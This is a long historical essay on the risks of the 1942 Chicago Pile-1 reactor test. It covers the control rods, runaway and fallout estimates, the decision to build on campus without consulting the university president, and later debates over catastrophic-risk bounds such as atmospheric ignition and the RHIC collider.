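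Electromagnetic catches held two automatic safety rods outside the pile. Three neutron detectors each controlled a relay on a single circuit, which the report calls the "SCRAM" line. If any relay opened, the catches released the rods and weights pulled them in within about two seconds, though the designers had hoped for less than one. A power cut would also have released the rods, because the catches needed current to hold. Opening a relay also drove in a motorized regulating rod, which took 20 seconds.

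The team relied on people as well as machinery to stop the reaction. A further rod, called Zip, hung from a rope tied to the balcony rail, and Norman Hilberry, Compton's deputy, stood by with an axe to cut the rope. According to Argonne National Laboratory's *Argonne's Nuclear Science and Technology Legacy*, he later said he had felt "silly as hell" because everyone knew the science was right. Three more men stood on a platform above the pile, ready to flood it with a cadmium solution.

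These layers were not fully independent, because all of them worked by absorbing neutrons. The team knew that one strip could cancel an excess of 0.0006, but they had not tested the strips against a much larger excess. The rods also needed clear channels through the graphite. The builders worried that the timber frame might warp and shift the bricks, so they supported the part of the pile around the control rods with a graphite pier instead of wood.

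The automatic rods and the instruments that the operators watched all relied on the same kind of detector, a chamber filled with boron trifluoride gas. The instrument group later reported that these meters became far from linear as the intensity rose. A shared fault could have given the safety circuit and the operators wrong readings at the same time.

The axe and the cadmium solution both depended on people in the room with the pile noticing a problem, deciding what to do and acting. They had plenty of time with the power doubling once a minute, but would have had none if it had grown by a factor of e every half second. The solution would also have needed time to soak into a pile six metres high.

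Before the test, a colleague asked Fermi what he would do if something went wrong. According to the University of Chicago Magazine, he answered, "I will walk away—leisurely." His confidence was reasonable for a pile with an excess of 0.0006, but it depended on the excess staying that small.

### The runs of 2 and 12 December

On 2 December the team approached the critical point in steps, testing their understanding at each one. The electrically driven rods came out at 9:45 in the morning, and Zip soon after ten. At 10:37 Fermi had the physicist George Weil pull the last strip out until 13 feet of it remained in the pile. Fermi pointed to the place on the chart where the pen would level off, and it levelled off there. According to the U.S. Department of Energy pamphlet, he also predicted every later movement correctly. If the pile had been much closer to critical than he thought, the pen would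 have levelled off above his mark, or taken longer to settle, while the last strip was still well inside.

The false trip at 11:35 a.m. was useful because it showed that the detector, relay and rod worked together. The team reset the rod after lunch, and the reaction was self-sustaining by mid-afternoon.

Accounts disagree about how long the reaction then ran. The usual figure is 28 minutes, from 3:25 to 3:53. Herbert Anderson later put the start at 3:36, which is now the official time and would make the run 17 minutes long. Physics Today's *First self-sustaining nuclear reactor* (2015) gives 4.5 minutes.

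Fermi's figures show that the pile's power cannot have doubled every minute for all 28 minutes. That would have multiplied it by about 270 million. During construction, the foil reading at layer 54 already corresponded to about three thousandths of a watt from spontaneous neutrons alone, and reaching half a watt from there takes fewer than eight doublings. If the longer times are right, power probably rose much more slowly than the pile's maximum rate, perhaps because the last strip was not fully out. The 4.5 minutes may count only the steepest part of the rise.

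The accounts also differ on how the run ended. In the pamphlet, Fermi calls for Zip and Zinn puts it in. In Fermi's report, the automatic safety device acted when the power reached about half a watt. Either account would explain the sudden drop on the recorder chart.

On 12 December the team ran the pile at about 200 watts for around three-quarters of an hour and measured the radiation in and around the building. Fermi's report gives these readings:

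| Place | Milliroentgens per minute |
|---|---|
| Near the pile | 50 |
| Far side of the pile room | 6 |
| Corridors beside the room | 2 |
| Ellis Street, nearer pavement | 0.05 |
| Ellis Street, farther pavement | 0.01 |
| Control reading | 0.001 |

Fermi explains that they raised the power no higher because they had to keep the radiation outside the building well below the tolerance dose, the amount then thought safe for workers, which was about 100 milliroentgens a day. Someone who stood on the nearer pavement throughout the test would have received about 2 milliroentgens, or about 70 if the pile had run all day at the same power. Someone standing near the pile would have reached the daily limit in two minutes.

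Because the pile had no shield to protect people, radiation limited its safe power long before heat did. The National Park Service (2023) writes that the pile had "no safety features", by which it means shielding and cooling. The pile did have several ways to stop the reaction.

### Why it could not explode like a bomb

A bomb needs a chain reaction carried by fast neutrons, with each generation lasting about a hundred-millionth of a second, so that it can release an enormous amount of energy before the material flies apart. Natural uranium cannot sustain such a reaction. Snell recalls that measurements by the Chicago cyclotron group showed that uranium metal would need more than 12 times its natural share of uranium-235 to do so.

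The pile worked only because graphite slowed its neutrons, and slowing them took time. That limited how fast any runaway could grow, regardless of whether the forecast of the critical size was right. The lattice's average k was about 1.054, so even an infinitely large pile with no leakage and no control strips could not have exceeded k = 1 by more than 0.054. With each neutron generation lasting a thousandth of a second, its power would have grown by a factor of e about every fiftieth of a second. That is very fast for a human operator, but about two million times slower than a bomb.

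The pile also had no cooling water to flash into steam, as happened at Chernobyl in 1986. A very fast rise in power might have cracked or melted uranium lumps and thrown material about, but it could not have produced a nuclear explosion.

### What heat would have done to the reaction

Esposito and Pisanti note that the Chicago group had studied beforehand how temperature would affect the pile's stability. The main effect is stabilizing. When uranium-238 gets hotter, its nuclei move faster, which widens the range of neutron speeds at which they capture neutrons. This leaves fewer neutrons for fission, so the effective multiplication factor falls. It falls quickly because most of the heat (about 92 per cent, according to a later Fermi patent that Esposito and Pisanti describe) appears in the uranium itself. Warmer graphite probably lowered the factor too, at least in a new pile.

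A rough figure from later graphite reactors is a loss of 0.00002 for each degree the uranium warms. The estimates below use that value and ignore the graphite's effect.

If everyone had left the real pile running with all its strips out, and the automatic rods had also failed, its excess of 0.0006 would have disappeared once the uranium had warmed by about 30 °C. Starting from half a watt, the pile would have taken roughly half an hour to warm that much, and by then it would have been producing several megawatts or more. The power would then have fallen to the level needed to keep the pile warm, perhaps tens of kilowatts, and stayed there until someone put a strip back. Fermi's patent suggests that the graphite and uranium could have withstood this, since it states that the rebuilt pile, which also had no cooling system, could run at 10 megawatts for short periods.

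A runaway would have done more harm to the people nearby than to the pile. Reaching that temperature would have taken between 0.4 and 8 billion joules, depending on how much heat had spread from the uranium into the graphite. If radiation rose in proportion to energy, the readings of 12 December imply a dose of at least 1,700 roentgens near the pile, several times the lethal level. The dose on the nearer pavement would have been about 2 to 30 roentgens, well above the limits of the time but too low to cause immediate illness. The runaway that was physically possible on 2 December was therefore mainly a danger to people in the room, and it could have happened only if nobody had intervened for half an hour.

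### An upper estimate for a worse pile

A worse accident would have required a more reactive pile, such as the complete sphere of the original design, with an excess of perhaps 0.008. Nobody appears to have published an analysis of what a runaway in the Chicago pile would have done, but such analyses exist for later machines. *Analysis of Transients in the SRP Test Pile* (Church, 1976) examines an upper-limit accident in a test pile at the Savannah River plant in South Carolina. *A Review of Criticality Accidents* (Stratton, 1967) collects 34 cases in which a chain reaction surged by accident.

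The following estimate is therefore only an illustration. It assumes that the reaction somehow heated all 350 tonnes of graphite by 1,000 °C. This would take about 1.6 × 10²² fissions and use up about 6 grams of uranium-235, allowing for the fact that hot graphite takes in about twice as much heat per degree as graphite at room temperature. The energy would equal that of about 120 tonnes of TNT, but it would be released as heat throughout a very large mass, over minutes or hours.

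The assumption is probably too pessimistic. If the excess fell by 0.00002 per degree, a temperature rise of 400 °C would eliminate an excess of 0.008, with about a third of the energy that the assumption implies. A fire could have heated the pile further, but burning does not create fission products.

A fire is the most likely way radioactive material could have reached the city. The pile stood on a timber frame inside a bag of rubberized cloth, and hot uranium metal burns readily in air. The two substances that matter most for comparison are caesium-137, which contaminates land for decades, and iodine-131, which collects in the thyroid gland and has a half-life of eight days.

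| Substance | Total in the pile after 1.6 × 10²² fissions | Release from a real accident |
|---|---|---|
| Caesium-137 | 0.7 terabecquerels | about 85,000 (Chernobyl, 1986) |
| Iodine-131 | about 470 terabecquerels | 740 to 1,800 (Windscale, 1957) |

Even if all the pile's caesium had escaped, it would have been about 1/100,000 of the amount Chernobyl released, far too little to turn Chicago into a lasting exclusion zone. The pile was new and held almost no fission products when it started, whereas Chernobyl's reactor had built them up over years of running at high power.

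The iodine result is less comforting, because the total is between a quarter and two-thirds of what escaped in the fire at Windscale, a British plutonium reactor. After that fire, the authorities banned milk from about 500 square kilometres of farmland. A fire in Chicago would have released only part of the iodine, and few cows were grazing in December. But many more people would have breathed the smoke in Chicago than at Windscale, which stood on a thinly populated coast. During the first day, fission products that decay even faster would have added to the dose.

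Direct radiation would have been the greatest danger near the pile. Scaling the readings of 12 December up to the 1,000 °C case gives about 2,000 roentgens on the nearer pavement of Ellis Street and 400 on the farther one. Anyone who stayed there throughout would probably have died. The dose would have fallen quickly with distance, so the danger would have been limited to the stadium and the nearest streets.

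Later accidents fit the idea that the people beside an experiment bear most of the danger. Louis Slotin, who was in the squash court on 2 December, co-wrote the Los Alamos report on prompt critical bursts. In May 1946, a plutonium assembly he was adjusting by hand became prompt critical for an instant, and he died nine days later. The others in the room survived the first weeks, and the building was undamaged.

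### What the team had not measured

On 2 December the team knew very well how the pile behaved near the critical point, but they had much less evidence about how it would behave far beyond it.

They had calculated the effect of heat, but this pile produced too little heat for them to observe it. Running at half a watt for 28 minutes would warm it by a few millionths of a degree, and the 200-watt run would warm it by only about two thousandths of a degree. The instrument group wrote afterwards that the pile seemed to have a stable relationship between temperature and multiplication. That conclusion must have come from calculation or from changes in room temperature.

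The figure for the share of delayed neutrons came from a laboratory sample, and the shutdown rods had worked only against small excesses. The radiation in the street was unknown on 2 December because nobody could measure it until the pile had run. No wartime estimate of how much radioactive material a fire might release, or where the wind would carry it, seems to have survived.

Few of these gaps mattered at an excess of 0.0006 and a power of half a watt, but all of them would have mattered if the pile had been prompt critical. The safety of the test therefore depended mostly on keeping the excess small, and the team used its neutron counts to do that.

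## Why was the pile built in Chicago, and was the decision justified?

Arthur Compton had planned to run the pile in a forest about 17 miles from Stagg Field. He switched to the university in early November 1942 because the building in the forest was late and the materials were nearly ready. By 2 December the team had strong evidence that the test was safe, but much of that evidence did not exist when Compton decided. The switch brought the test forward by between six weeks and three months, and nobody outside the bomb project had a say in the decision.

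### The plan to build at Argonne

Compton had gathered the pile research in Chicago for reasons that had little to do with running a reactor there. The Manhattan District's internal history of the project (1946) lists a central location far from the coasts, space on the campus, a supply of trained physicists and chemists in the Midwest, and housing less scarce than in some other places. Robert Rosner, a professor at the university, adds in WBEZ's *Did City Officials Know About The Manhattan Project’s Work In Chicago?* that the planners thought New York too easy for enemy agents to reach.

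The project wanted to build the pile itself in the Argonne Forest, a county forest preserve southwest of the city. According to the University of Chicago's *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction*, Compton had found the land early in 1942. Colonel James Marshall, the army's district engineer, selected it in June, and the army leased 1,088 acres for one dollar. The site and the campus were about 17 miles apart by their coordinates, though published distances range from 15 to 25 miles. The Manhattan District gives security as the reason for keeping pile experiments away from population centres. The Department of Energy's *Production Reactor (Pile) Design* instead gives safety, quoting a plan to build where "the hazards would be minimized".

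Construction at Argonne began in September. The main building was due on 20 October, but the contractor could not guarantee it. Late in October the workers went on strike, and it soon became clear that the site would not be ready before the end of the year. Meanwhile, pure graphite was arriving sooner than expected. General Groves recalled in his memoir, *Now It Can Be Told* (1962), that Compton then asked why they should wait for Argonne. Isegoria's blog post *He was invited by Compton on the ground that he was the* (2025) reprints the passage.

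Compton also had deadlines. He had forecast a chain reaction by 1 January 1943. On 5 October Groves had visited the laboratory and given it a week to settle the design of the plutonium-producing piles, saying that even a wrong decision was better than none. Compton's plan in response called for Fermi's pile to be running by the end of the year. Waiting for Argonne would have meant missing both dates.

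### Compton's check

In early November Fermi proposed to Compton that they build the pile under the Stagg Field stands, where Fermi's group was already stacking small test piles. Compton wrote in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that he carefully checked Fermi's calculations. They showed that the power would take some minutes to double, which would leave plenty of time to adjust the rods.

Compton's check covered only what would happen if the team kept the pile very close to critical. The doubling time depends on the excess multiplication, and on modern figures a pile that doubles its power every three minutes has an excess of only about 0.0003. The finished pile had twice that excess with all its strips out, and doubled its power in about a minute. The pile planned in early November, a full sphere of 75 layers, could have had a far larger excess. Keeping the pile that close to critical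 depended on Fermi's plan for counting neutrons and moving the rods, and on people carrying out the plan.

Compton then told Fermi to go ahead, but did not first ask Robert Maynard Hutchins, the university's president and a lawyer by training. Compton later admitted that protocol required him to ask. But he thought Hutchins could not judge the hazard and, with the university's welfare to consider, could only have refused. "And this answer would have been wrong," Compton wrote, so he took the responsibility himself.

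According to the Department of Energy, Compton feared rejection, so he sought approval from neither the university nor Groves. Compton's own words support the claim that he feared a refusal from Hutchins, the university's president. It is less clear why he would have expected Groves to refuse, since Groves had been pressing him to hurry.

### The disclosure of 14 November

Compton did not tell the president of his own university about the decision to build the pile in Chicago, but on 14 November he told the S-1 Executive Committee. This was the small group of senior scientists, including Compton, who directed the atomic research for the government. Its chairman, James Conant, a chemist and the president of Harvard, reportedly turned white, but nobody objected.

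Accounts of Groves's part conflict. According to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, Compton had made the decision without informing him or the committee. In his memoir, Groves writes that he went over Compton's suggestion with him and expressed "serious misgivings", but chose not to interfere. Both accounts can be true if they spoke on or after 14 November, but in that case Groves's wording makes the matter sound more open than it was when he heard of it.

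The news led Groves and a group of scientists, including Ernest Lawrence and J. Robert Oppenheimer, to spend several days reviewing the test. They concluded that it posed little danger and rested on sound theory. They also considered a question unrelated to safety, which was whether a pile would yield usable plutonium at all. British scientists had raised doubts about this, but the reviewers decided that it probably would.

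Fermi's crews started stacking graphite on 16 November, two days after the meeting, so they had probably begun before the reviewers finished. A photograph that the U.S. Department of Energy dates to 24 November shows layers 27 to 29. The pile was still far from critical then and did not come close until the last days of the month. An unfavourable review would therefore have come in time to prevent any harm, but acting on it would have meant moving hundreds of tons of material that the crews were stacking.

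Groves had asked Warren Lewis, a chemical engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to lead another committee to compare the different ways of making bomb material. According to Smyth, its members were chosen for their engineering background and were appraising the Chicago project on the day of the test. One of them, Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont, watched the test at Compton's invitation. The committee was judging whether the plutonium process would work, so it added nothing to the safety review, but it gave Compton another reason to want a working pile that week.

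Much of the personal detail comes from recollections written long after the test succeeded, though they may well be accurate. Compton described his check, and his reasons for bypassing Hutchins, 14 years later, and Groves recorded his misgivings after 20 years. The report that Conant turned white comes from a 1987 memoir by Kenneth Nichols, an army engineer on the project. The evidence for the Argonne building's history and the neutron readings is stronger, since the Manhattan District compiled its account of the building in 1946 and Fermi recorded the readings in his wartime report.

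### Did the evidence support the test?

The physical case for building in Chicago was good even in early November. The team had measured k in many small piles and knew roughly what share of the neutrons was delayed. It planned to run the pile at very low power, so few radioactive products would build up. It could also approach the critical point in steps, and stop or go back at any of them.

The reviewers also had some experimental evidence about heat. The Manhattan District lists "thermal stability" experiments among the work on the small laboratory piles, and these pointed to the same stabilizing effect that the team had calculated.

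Still, in early November the most important safeguards were only plans. There were no readings from the growing pile, no trend pointing to criticality at layer 56 and no proof that one strip could hold the reaction down. All of these existed by the morning of 2 December. It therefore makes sense to judge Compton's decision to build in the city separately from Fermi's decision to pull out the last strip. Compton relied on results from small piles, a calculation and his trust in Fermi, while Fermi had about two weeks of measurements of the actual pile. Compton's choice was defensible mainly because it could be reversed until the end of November.

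The case for Chicago was weakest on the size of a possible accident. Groves, the officer who says he carried the ultimate responsibility, recalled that if the pile had exploded, "no one knew just how far the danger would extend". Physicists could have made a rough estimate in 1942 by working out how much energy the reaction could release before heat stopped it. They would probably have found that the danger was greatest in the stadium and the nearest streets, with smoke from a fire as the main threat further away. Groves does not mention receiving such an estimate.

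There is also some reason to discount Compton's confidence. Groves describes a letter in which Compton put the chance of producing plutonium at 99 per cent and the chance of a successful bomb at 90 per cent, with the first bomb to be delivered in 1944. Groves called this by far the most optimistic estimate he received before the first explosion, and thought that existing knowledge did not justify it. The first bomb was ready in July 1945. An industrial programme is much harder to forecast than a doubling time, so Compton's optimism here does not make his safety check wrong. But his optimism and his deadline are good reasons to want a second opinion from someone who had neither.

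The review was only partly independent. Lawrence and Oppenheimer were excellent physicists, and Lawrence had some incentive to find fault because he led the work on a rival way of making bomb material. But that incentive was to question whether the pile would work, rather than whether it was safe. Everyone on the review wanted the bomb quickly, and nobody had the job of representing the people who lived around the stadium.

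Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson, the Atomic Energy Commission's official historians, considered all this in *The New World* and still judged that a gamble remained. The U.S. Department of Energy quotes them as calling the test a "possibly catastrophic experiment" in one of the most crowded parts of the country. "Gamble" seems fair, because safety depended on people keeping the excess reactivity small and on rods that the team had never tested against a large excess. An accident could more plausibly have been catastrophic for the neighbourhood than for the city, because the new pile held so little radioactive material.

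### What would waiting have cost?

If the Argonne building had been ready at the end of December, Fermi could have started stacking around New Year. The crews built the actual pile in just over two weeks, so a pile at Argonne would have become critical around mid-January, about six weeks later than the actual one did. The Manhattan District dates the building's completion to early 1943. If that means mid-February, the test would have happened in early March, about three months late.

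It is hard to say how much this delay would have held up the bomb. The designers of the production piles needed better values of k, and according to the Department of Energy they could not complete their engineering studies until Fermi's pile provided them. But according to Atomic Archive, the committee that heard Compton's news on 14 November also approved taking the pile programme straight to full scale without a pilot plant, before it had Fermi's result. The first large reactor at Hanford did not start until September 1944, after its builders had solved difficult problems with cooling and with sealing the uranium in cans. A six-week delay at the start would probably have delayed the bomb by less than six weeks, perhaps two or three.

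Compton's staff would have considered even that a serious loss of time. Hilberry recalls in *Those early days as we remember them* that they believed national survival was at stake and feared the Germans might be 18 months to two years ahead. He writes that "time was our only basic currency". The physicist Alvin Graves once came in on his day off because the thought of the Nazis pushing ahead had kept him awake.

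Taken literally, Hilberry's figures weaken the case for hurrying, because six weeks is only 6 to 8 per cent of a lead of that length, and saving them would not have closed the gap. Saving six weeks mattered only if the finish was going to be close, which nobody could rule out. Suppose Compton had thought either side might finish first by anything up to two years, with every gap equally likely. A six-week delay in the bomb would then have had about a 3 per cent chance of changing who won, and a three-week delay about half that.

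For someone who expected a German bomb to mean defeat, a 1 or 2 per cent chance of that outcome could easily outweigh a smaller chance of an accident that killed people near a stadium. So urgency was a strong argument, given what people on the project believed, but it would have been nearly as strong for a much more dangerous pile. It also rested on a view of the German programme that nobody in Chicago could check. The Germans had in fact decided in 1942 against an all-out effort to build a bomb, and none of their piles ever became critical. Compton could not have known this, so it does not count against him.

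The team could also have taken a middle course between Chicago and waiting, by stacking the pile under Stagg Field to about layer 51, with the cadmium in place, and making it critical only at Argonne. By that layer, the neutron counts would have located the critical point to within a layer or so, shown whether the materials were good enough, and given the designers a better value of k. The project would have lost some practice in controlling a live reaction and a demonstration for doubters such as the visiting engineers. It would also have had to move the pile and restack it, but it did that a few months later anyway. Nobody appears to have proposed this. If the idea is sound, the project could have made its most urgent measurements without going critical in the city, and much of what it gained by doing so was persuasion.

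### Could Hutchins only have said no?

Compton said he did not ask Hutchins because Hutchins could not have judged the hazard and would have been forced to refuse by his duty to the university. Almost any expert who wants to bypass a superior could make similar arguments.

The first reason is weak, because courts and university presidents often consult experts to decide questions they cannot work out themselves. As a former law school dean, Hutchins would have known how to do this. He could have asked for the opinion of a physicist with no stake in the timetable. He could also have approved the test with conditions, such as clearing the nearby buildings while it ran or setting a written limit on the excess multiplication.

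The second reason is stronger, because Hutchins was responsible for the university and not for the war. But if his duties made him the wrong person to weigh a local danger against a national one, the decision belonged to someone responsible for both, such as President Roosevelt, who had authorised the work under his war powers, or Groves, who was running it for the army. Compton was a poor substitute, since he was a dean of the university, the director of the project and the author of the forecast that the pile had to meet.

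His claim that a refusal would have been wrong also relies on how things turned out. A refusal in early November would have moved the pile to Argonne a few weeks later, but it would not have ended the project.

In Compton's defence, he probably sincerely thought it unfair to ask Hutchins. He spared Hutchins from having to either block war work or share the blame for a secret danger on his own campus. It was decent of Compton to accept the blame himself, but that did not protect the neighbours, and he could not have made up for their losses.

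Hutchins also could not have consented on behalf of people walking past the stadium, because his authority over the squash court did not extend to them. Secrecy made it impossible to ask them, but the project could still have given one cleared official the sole task of arguing their side, which would have been well short of consent but more than they got.

The plan seems better authorized after 14 November than before it, because from then on Groves, the officer the government had put in charge of the project, knew about it. He had doubts but allowed it to continue, which amounts to passive approval. Groves later wrote that he carried the ultimate responsibility, and Compton wrote that he had assumed it himself. Since both claimed responsibility for the same decision, probably nobody had settled beforehand who was to make it.

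### Where reactor builders put their next piles

The pile did not stay in the city long. After the 200-watt run of 12 December, the team went back to half a watt because of the radiation and kept the pile at that level in the squash court until the end of February 1943. They then took it apart and rebuilt it at Argonne with more uranium, behind concrete walls five feet thick and under a roof of lead and wood. The Manhattan District dates the rebuilt pile's first chain reaction to May, though other accounts give March.

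Argonne National Laboratory's *Those early days as we remember them* says the pile was moved because the later experiments were "deemed too dangerous to conduct in a major city". This is weaker evidence against the December test than it may appear, because the danger was steady radiation from an unshielded machine at higher power, not a new fear of a runaway. The team was willing to keep running the pile at half a watt for nearly three months after the demonstration, when there was much less need to hurry, though by then it had a working pile to learn from.

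The builders wanted much more distance for large reactors. Groves decided that even Oak Ridge, the project's site in rural Tennessee, was too close to Knoxville for the full-scale plutonium reactors. In December 1942 he and DuPont's engineers specified that a new site must have a restricted area of at least 12 by 16 miles, with no town of more than 1,000 people within 20 miles. Hanford met these requirements after the government ordered about 1,500 residents to leave.

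After the war the Atomic Energy Commission set up a Reactor Safeguard Committee, with the physicist Edward Teller as chairman, to advise on the dangers of proposed reactors. Hewlett and Duncan (1972), in *Atomic Shield*, the second volume of the commission's official history, treat reactor safeguards in the same chapter as the choice of a remote reactor site in Idaho. In 1950 the committee proposed a simple rule for the size of the zone around a reactor in which nobody should live:

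R = 0.01 × √P.

Here R is the radius in miles and P is the reactor's heat output in kilowatts. The square root makes rough physical sense because a reactor that has run for a long time holds radioactive material in proportion to its power, and the dose from a release falls off roughly with the square of the distance. A reactor with four times the power therefore needs twice the distance to keep the dose the same.

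| Power | Radius of the exclusion zone |
|---|---|
| Half a watt (the pile on 2 December) | 0.4 m |
| 200 watts (the pile on 12 December) | 7 m |
| 10 megawatts | 1.6 km |
| 250 megawatts (first Hanford reactor, as designed) | 8 km |
| 3,000 megawatts (a large modern power reactor) | 28 km |

At 200 watts, the rule gives a radius of about 7 metres (24 feet). The pile was nearly 8 metres across, so a zone of that radius, measured from its centre, would have extended only about 3 metres beyond its side. At half a watt, the whole zone would have been inside the pile. By this rule, the Chicago test was not too close to its neighbours.

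That result mostly shows how badly the rule fits a first test. The rule assumes a reactor with a shield, which the pile did not have. At 200 watts, a person on the far side of the pile room, probably outside the 7-metre circle, would have received the daily tolerance dose in about 17 minutes. The rule also uses the intended operating power, whereas the worry in a first test is that the power will go higher. How high depends on the excess multiplication, which is not in the formula. If the pile had run away to 10 megawatts, the formula would have given a radius of one mile, enough to cover the campus and much of the surrounding neighbourhood. That figure is probably too large, because the rule assumes a reactor full of fission products and the pile had almost none. But the radius depends entirely on the power entered, and choosing that power requires an analysis of the accident.

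The formula does not account for how well a reactor is understood, so an untried design gets the same circle as a familiar one. It also leaves out the people who live just outside the circle, a gap that American regulators addressed in 1962 by adding separate distances for populated areas. For large reactors, the distances were so great that designers increasingly relied on strong containment buildings instead.

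An exclusion zone deals with part of the consent problem by removing the people closest to the danger. The farmers at Hanford had no more choice than the pile's neighbours in Chicago, but they had to leave before the reactors started. The people around Stagg Field stayed without knowing about the danger.

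## How far can a calculated risk bound justify a first experiment?

Compton approved the Chicago pile because Fermi's calculations showed it would be easy to control. Like any risk bound, that conclusion held only if the calculation behind it was right. When a calculated risk is very small, the chance of a mistake in the calculation can easily be larger than the risk itself.

### The formula for a flawed argument

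Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, write the problem as a formula:

P(harm) = P(harm | sound) × P(sound) + P(harm | flawed) × P(flawed)

"Sound" and "flawed" describe the safety argument, and P(harm | sound) means the probability of harm given that the argument is sound. A safety report normally gives only that probability, so readers have to estimate the other quantities themselves.

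Suppose a team calculates that an experiment has at most a one-in-a-million chance of causing a disaster. Suppose also that one in 1,000 arguments as good as theirs has a serious flaw, and that with such a flaw the chance of disaster would be 1 in 100. The overall probability is then

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about eleven in a million. Ten of those eleven come from the possible flaw. If the team refined its sums until the bound was one in a billion, the total would still be about ten in a million.

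Whether a chance of eleven in a million matters depends on the stakes. If the disaster would kill 100 people, that chance amounts to about 0.001 expected deaths, which few people would worry about, but if it would kill all 8 billion people alive, the expected deaths rise to about 88,000.

The figure of one flaw in 1,000 is a guess, but probably not a pessimistic one. Ord and colleagues cite a statistical model's estimate that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers would be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Hospital staff get about 1 to 2 per cent of drug doses wrong, even though a mistake can kill. Physicists writing a safety report have more time to check their work than nurses do, but their calculations are also longer.

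A risk calculation can be wrong in its background theory, its model of the particular case, or its arithmetic. In the nineteenth century Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, about a hundredth of its real age. Checking his arithmetic would not have revealed the mistake, because nobody yet knew that radioactivity heats rock. In 1999 NASA lost a Mars probe because one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones, and a careful check of the units would have saved it.

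The chance of harm given a flaw is harder to estimate, because most mistakes are harmless and there is rarely any data on the rest. Ord and colleagues argue that when the calculated risk is close to zero, this uncertainty can raise it but can hardly lower it. They also apply the argument to their own paper. Their main example revises a report's one-in-a-billion risk up to one in a million. If there were a 90 per cent chance that this revision was wrong, the best estimate would still be about one in ten million, a hundred times the report's figure.

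### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

The best-known safety calculation of the Manhattan Project concerned bombs, not the Chicago pile, and rested on theory alone. At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, Edward Teller raised the fear that an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere, as Wiescher and Langanke (2024) recount in *Manhattan Project Astrophysics*. The bomb would be hot enough to make light nuclei fuse, and fusion releases energy. If nitrogen nuclei in the air began to fuse, the heat might make their neighbours fuse too, and the reaction might spread around the world. J. Robert Oppenheimer travelled to see Compton and told him about it. In Compton's later account, retold in Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, they also discussed whether a bomb could ignite the hydrogen in the oceans.

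Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the analysis in Los Alamos report LA-602, dated 1946, the year after the first bomb test. They compared the energy hot air would gain from fusion with the energy it would lose as its electrons gave off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. The reaction can spread only if the gains exceed the losses.

Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. They assumed that every sufficiently energetic collision between two nitrogen nuclei would cause fusion, and that each fusion would release about as much energy as any common reaction could. Even so, the calculated energy losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* reprints this conclusion from the report's summary.

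The margin was narrowest at around 100 billion degrees, where the losses were only about 1.6 times the gains. But a bomb would have had to heat a ball of air more than 100 metres across to that temperature. By the report's method, that would require completely fissioning over 1,000 tonnes of uranium or plutonium, while the Nagasaki bomb fissioned about one kilogram. So the conclusion did not depend on the factor of 1.6 alone.

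"Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs" is about as good as an argument from theory can be. It uses assumptions chosen so that most errors would exaggerate the danger, and later measurements of nitrogen fusion gave lower rates than it had assumed. The paper still calls further work highly desirable, because the argument was complex and lacked experimental support. The remaining worry was that the air might burn in some way the paper had not modelled, which cautious inputs could not rule out.

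In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck published an interview with Compton that made the danger sound much less remote. She reported that he had decided not to go ahead with the bomb tests if the chance of global catastrophe proved greater than three in a million, and that the calculated figure had come out slightly lower. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, could find nothing in LA-602 that would yield such a number. Hans Bethe, who had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, thought the number far too large and suggested to Kent through an intermediary that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head".

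Compton apparently never corrected Buck's account, so Kent infers that he probably did give the figure of three in a million. If so, the figure is a rare record of how much risk a project leader thought he could accept on everyone's behalf, though it is worthless as an estimate of the actual risk. With about 2.3 billion people then alive, three in a million comes to roughly 7,000 expected deaths.

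### Colliders and the evidence from nature

Particle physicists have been able to supplement their calculations with evidence from nature, where versions of their experiments have already happened. In 1999 the press reported fears about the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), a machine at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York that smashes gold nuclei together. The main worry was strangelets, hypothetical lumps of matter that might convert any ordinary matter they touched into strange matter, and eventually the whole Earth.

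*Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* (Jaffe, Busza and colleagues) argued from theory that such a disaster required four unlikely conditions. Strange matter would have to be stable, small lumps of it would have to last long enough to do harm, the collider would have to be able to make them, and they would need a negative charge to attract nuclei.

They also pointed to cosmic rays, fast particles from space. Iron nuclei in cosmic rays have struck lunar iron about 10²⁸ times, at energies similar to those of earlier accelerators, without destroying the Moon. RHIC would produce only about 2 × 10¹¹ gold collisions in ten years. The evidence from natural collisions was even stronger against another feared disaster, in which a collision would trigger a change in empty space that spread at the speed of light. About 10⁴⁷ comparable collisions have happened close enough that such a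 change would have reached us, which puts the risk from RHIC below 2 × 10⁻³⁶.

The comparison with nature is less direct for strangelets. A strangelet produced by a cosmic ray hitting the Moon would be moving fast and might break up before it could do harm, whereas one produced in a collider could be almost at rest. Gold is also much rarer than iron in cosmic rays. Jaffe and colleagues acknowledged that sufficiently unlikely assumptions about strangelets would make the evidence from the Moon irrelevant, but argued that no limit is possible if one allows arbitrarily bad physics, and that the theoretical arguments were enough by themselves.

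Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, objected to how the reviewers had interpreted their limits. A separate group, Arnon Dar, Alvaro de Rújula and Ulrich Heinz, had used the rate at which stars explode to put the risk below 2 × 10⁻⁸ over ten years. They called this a "safe and stringent upper bound" and added that it would be safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But that is 50 million ten-year periods, and 50 million times 2 × 10⁻⁸ is 1. At the limit they gave, the Earth's destruction would be more likely than not over that time.

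Kent also multiplied the ten-year limit by the world's population, then 6 billion, and got 120 expected deaths. He thought it clear that no government would have authorised RHIC if it had been certain to kill 120 people. The most cautious limit from Jaffe and colleagues, one in 100,000, allowed up to 60,000 expected deaths. The first version of their paper had described an even weaker limit, about one in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". They removed the phrase after Kent complained. According to *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the collider disputes, the press did not return to the subject when the errors became known.

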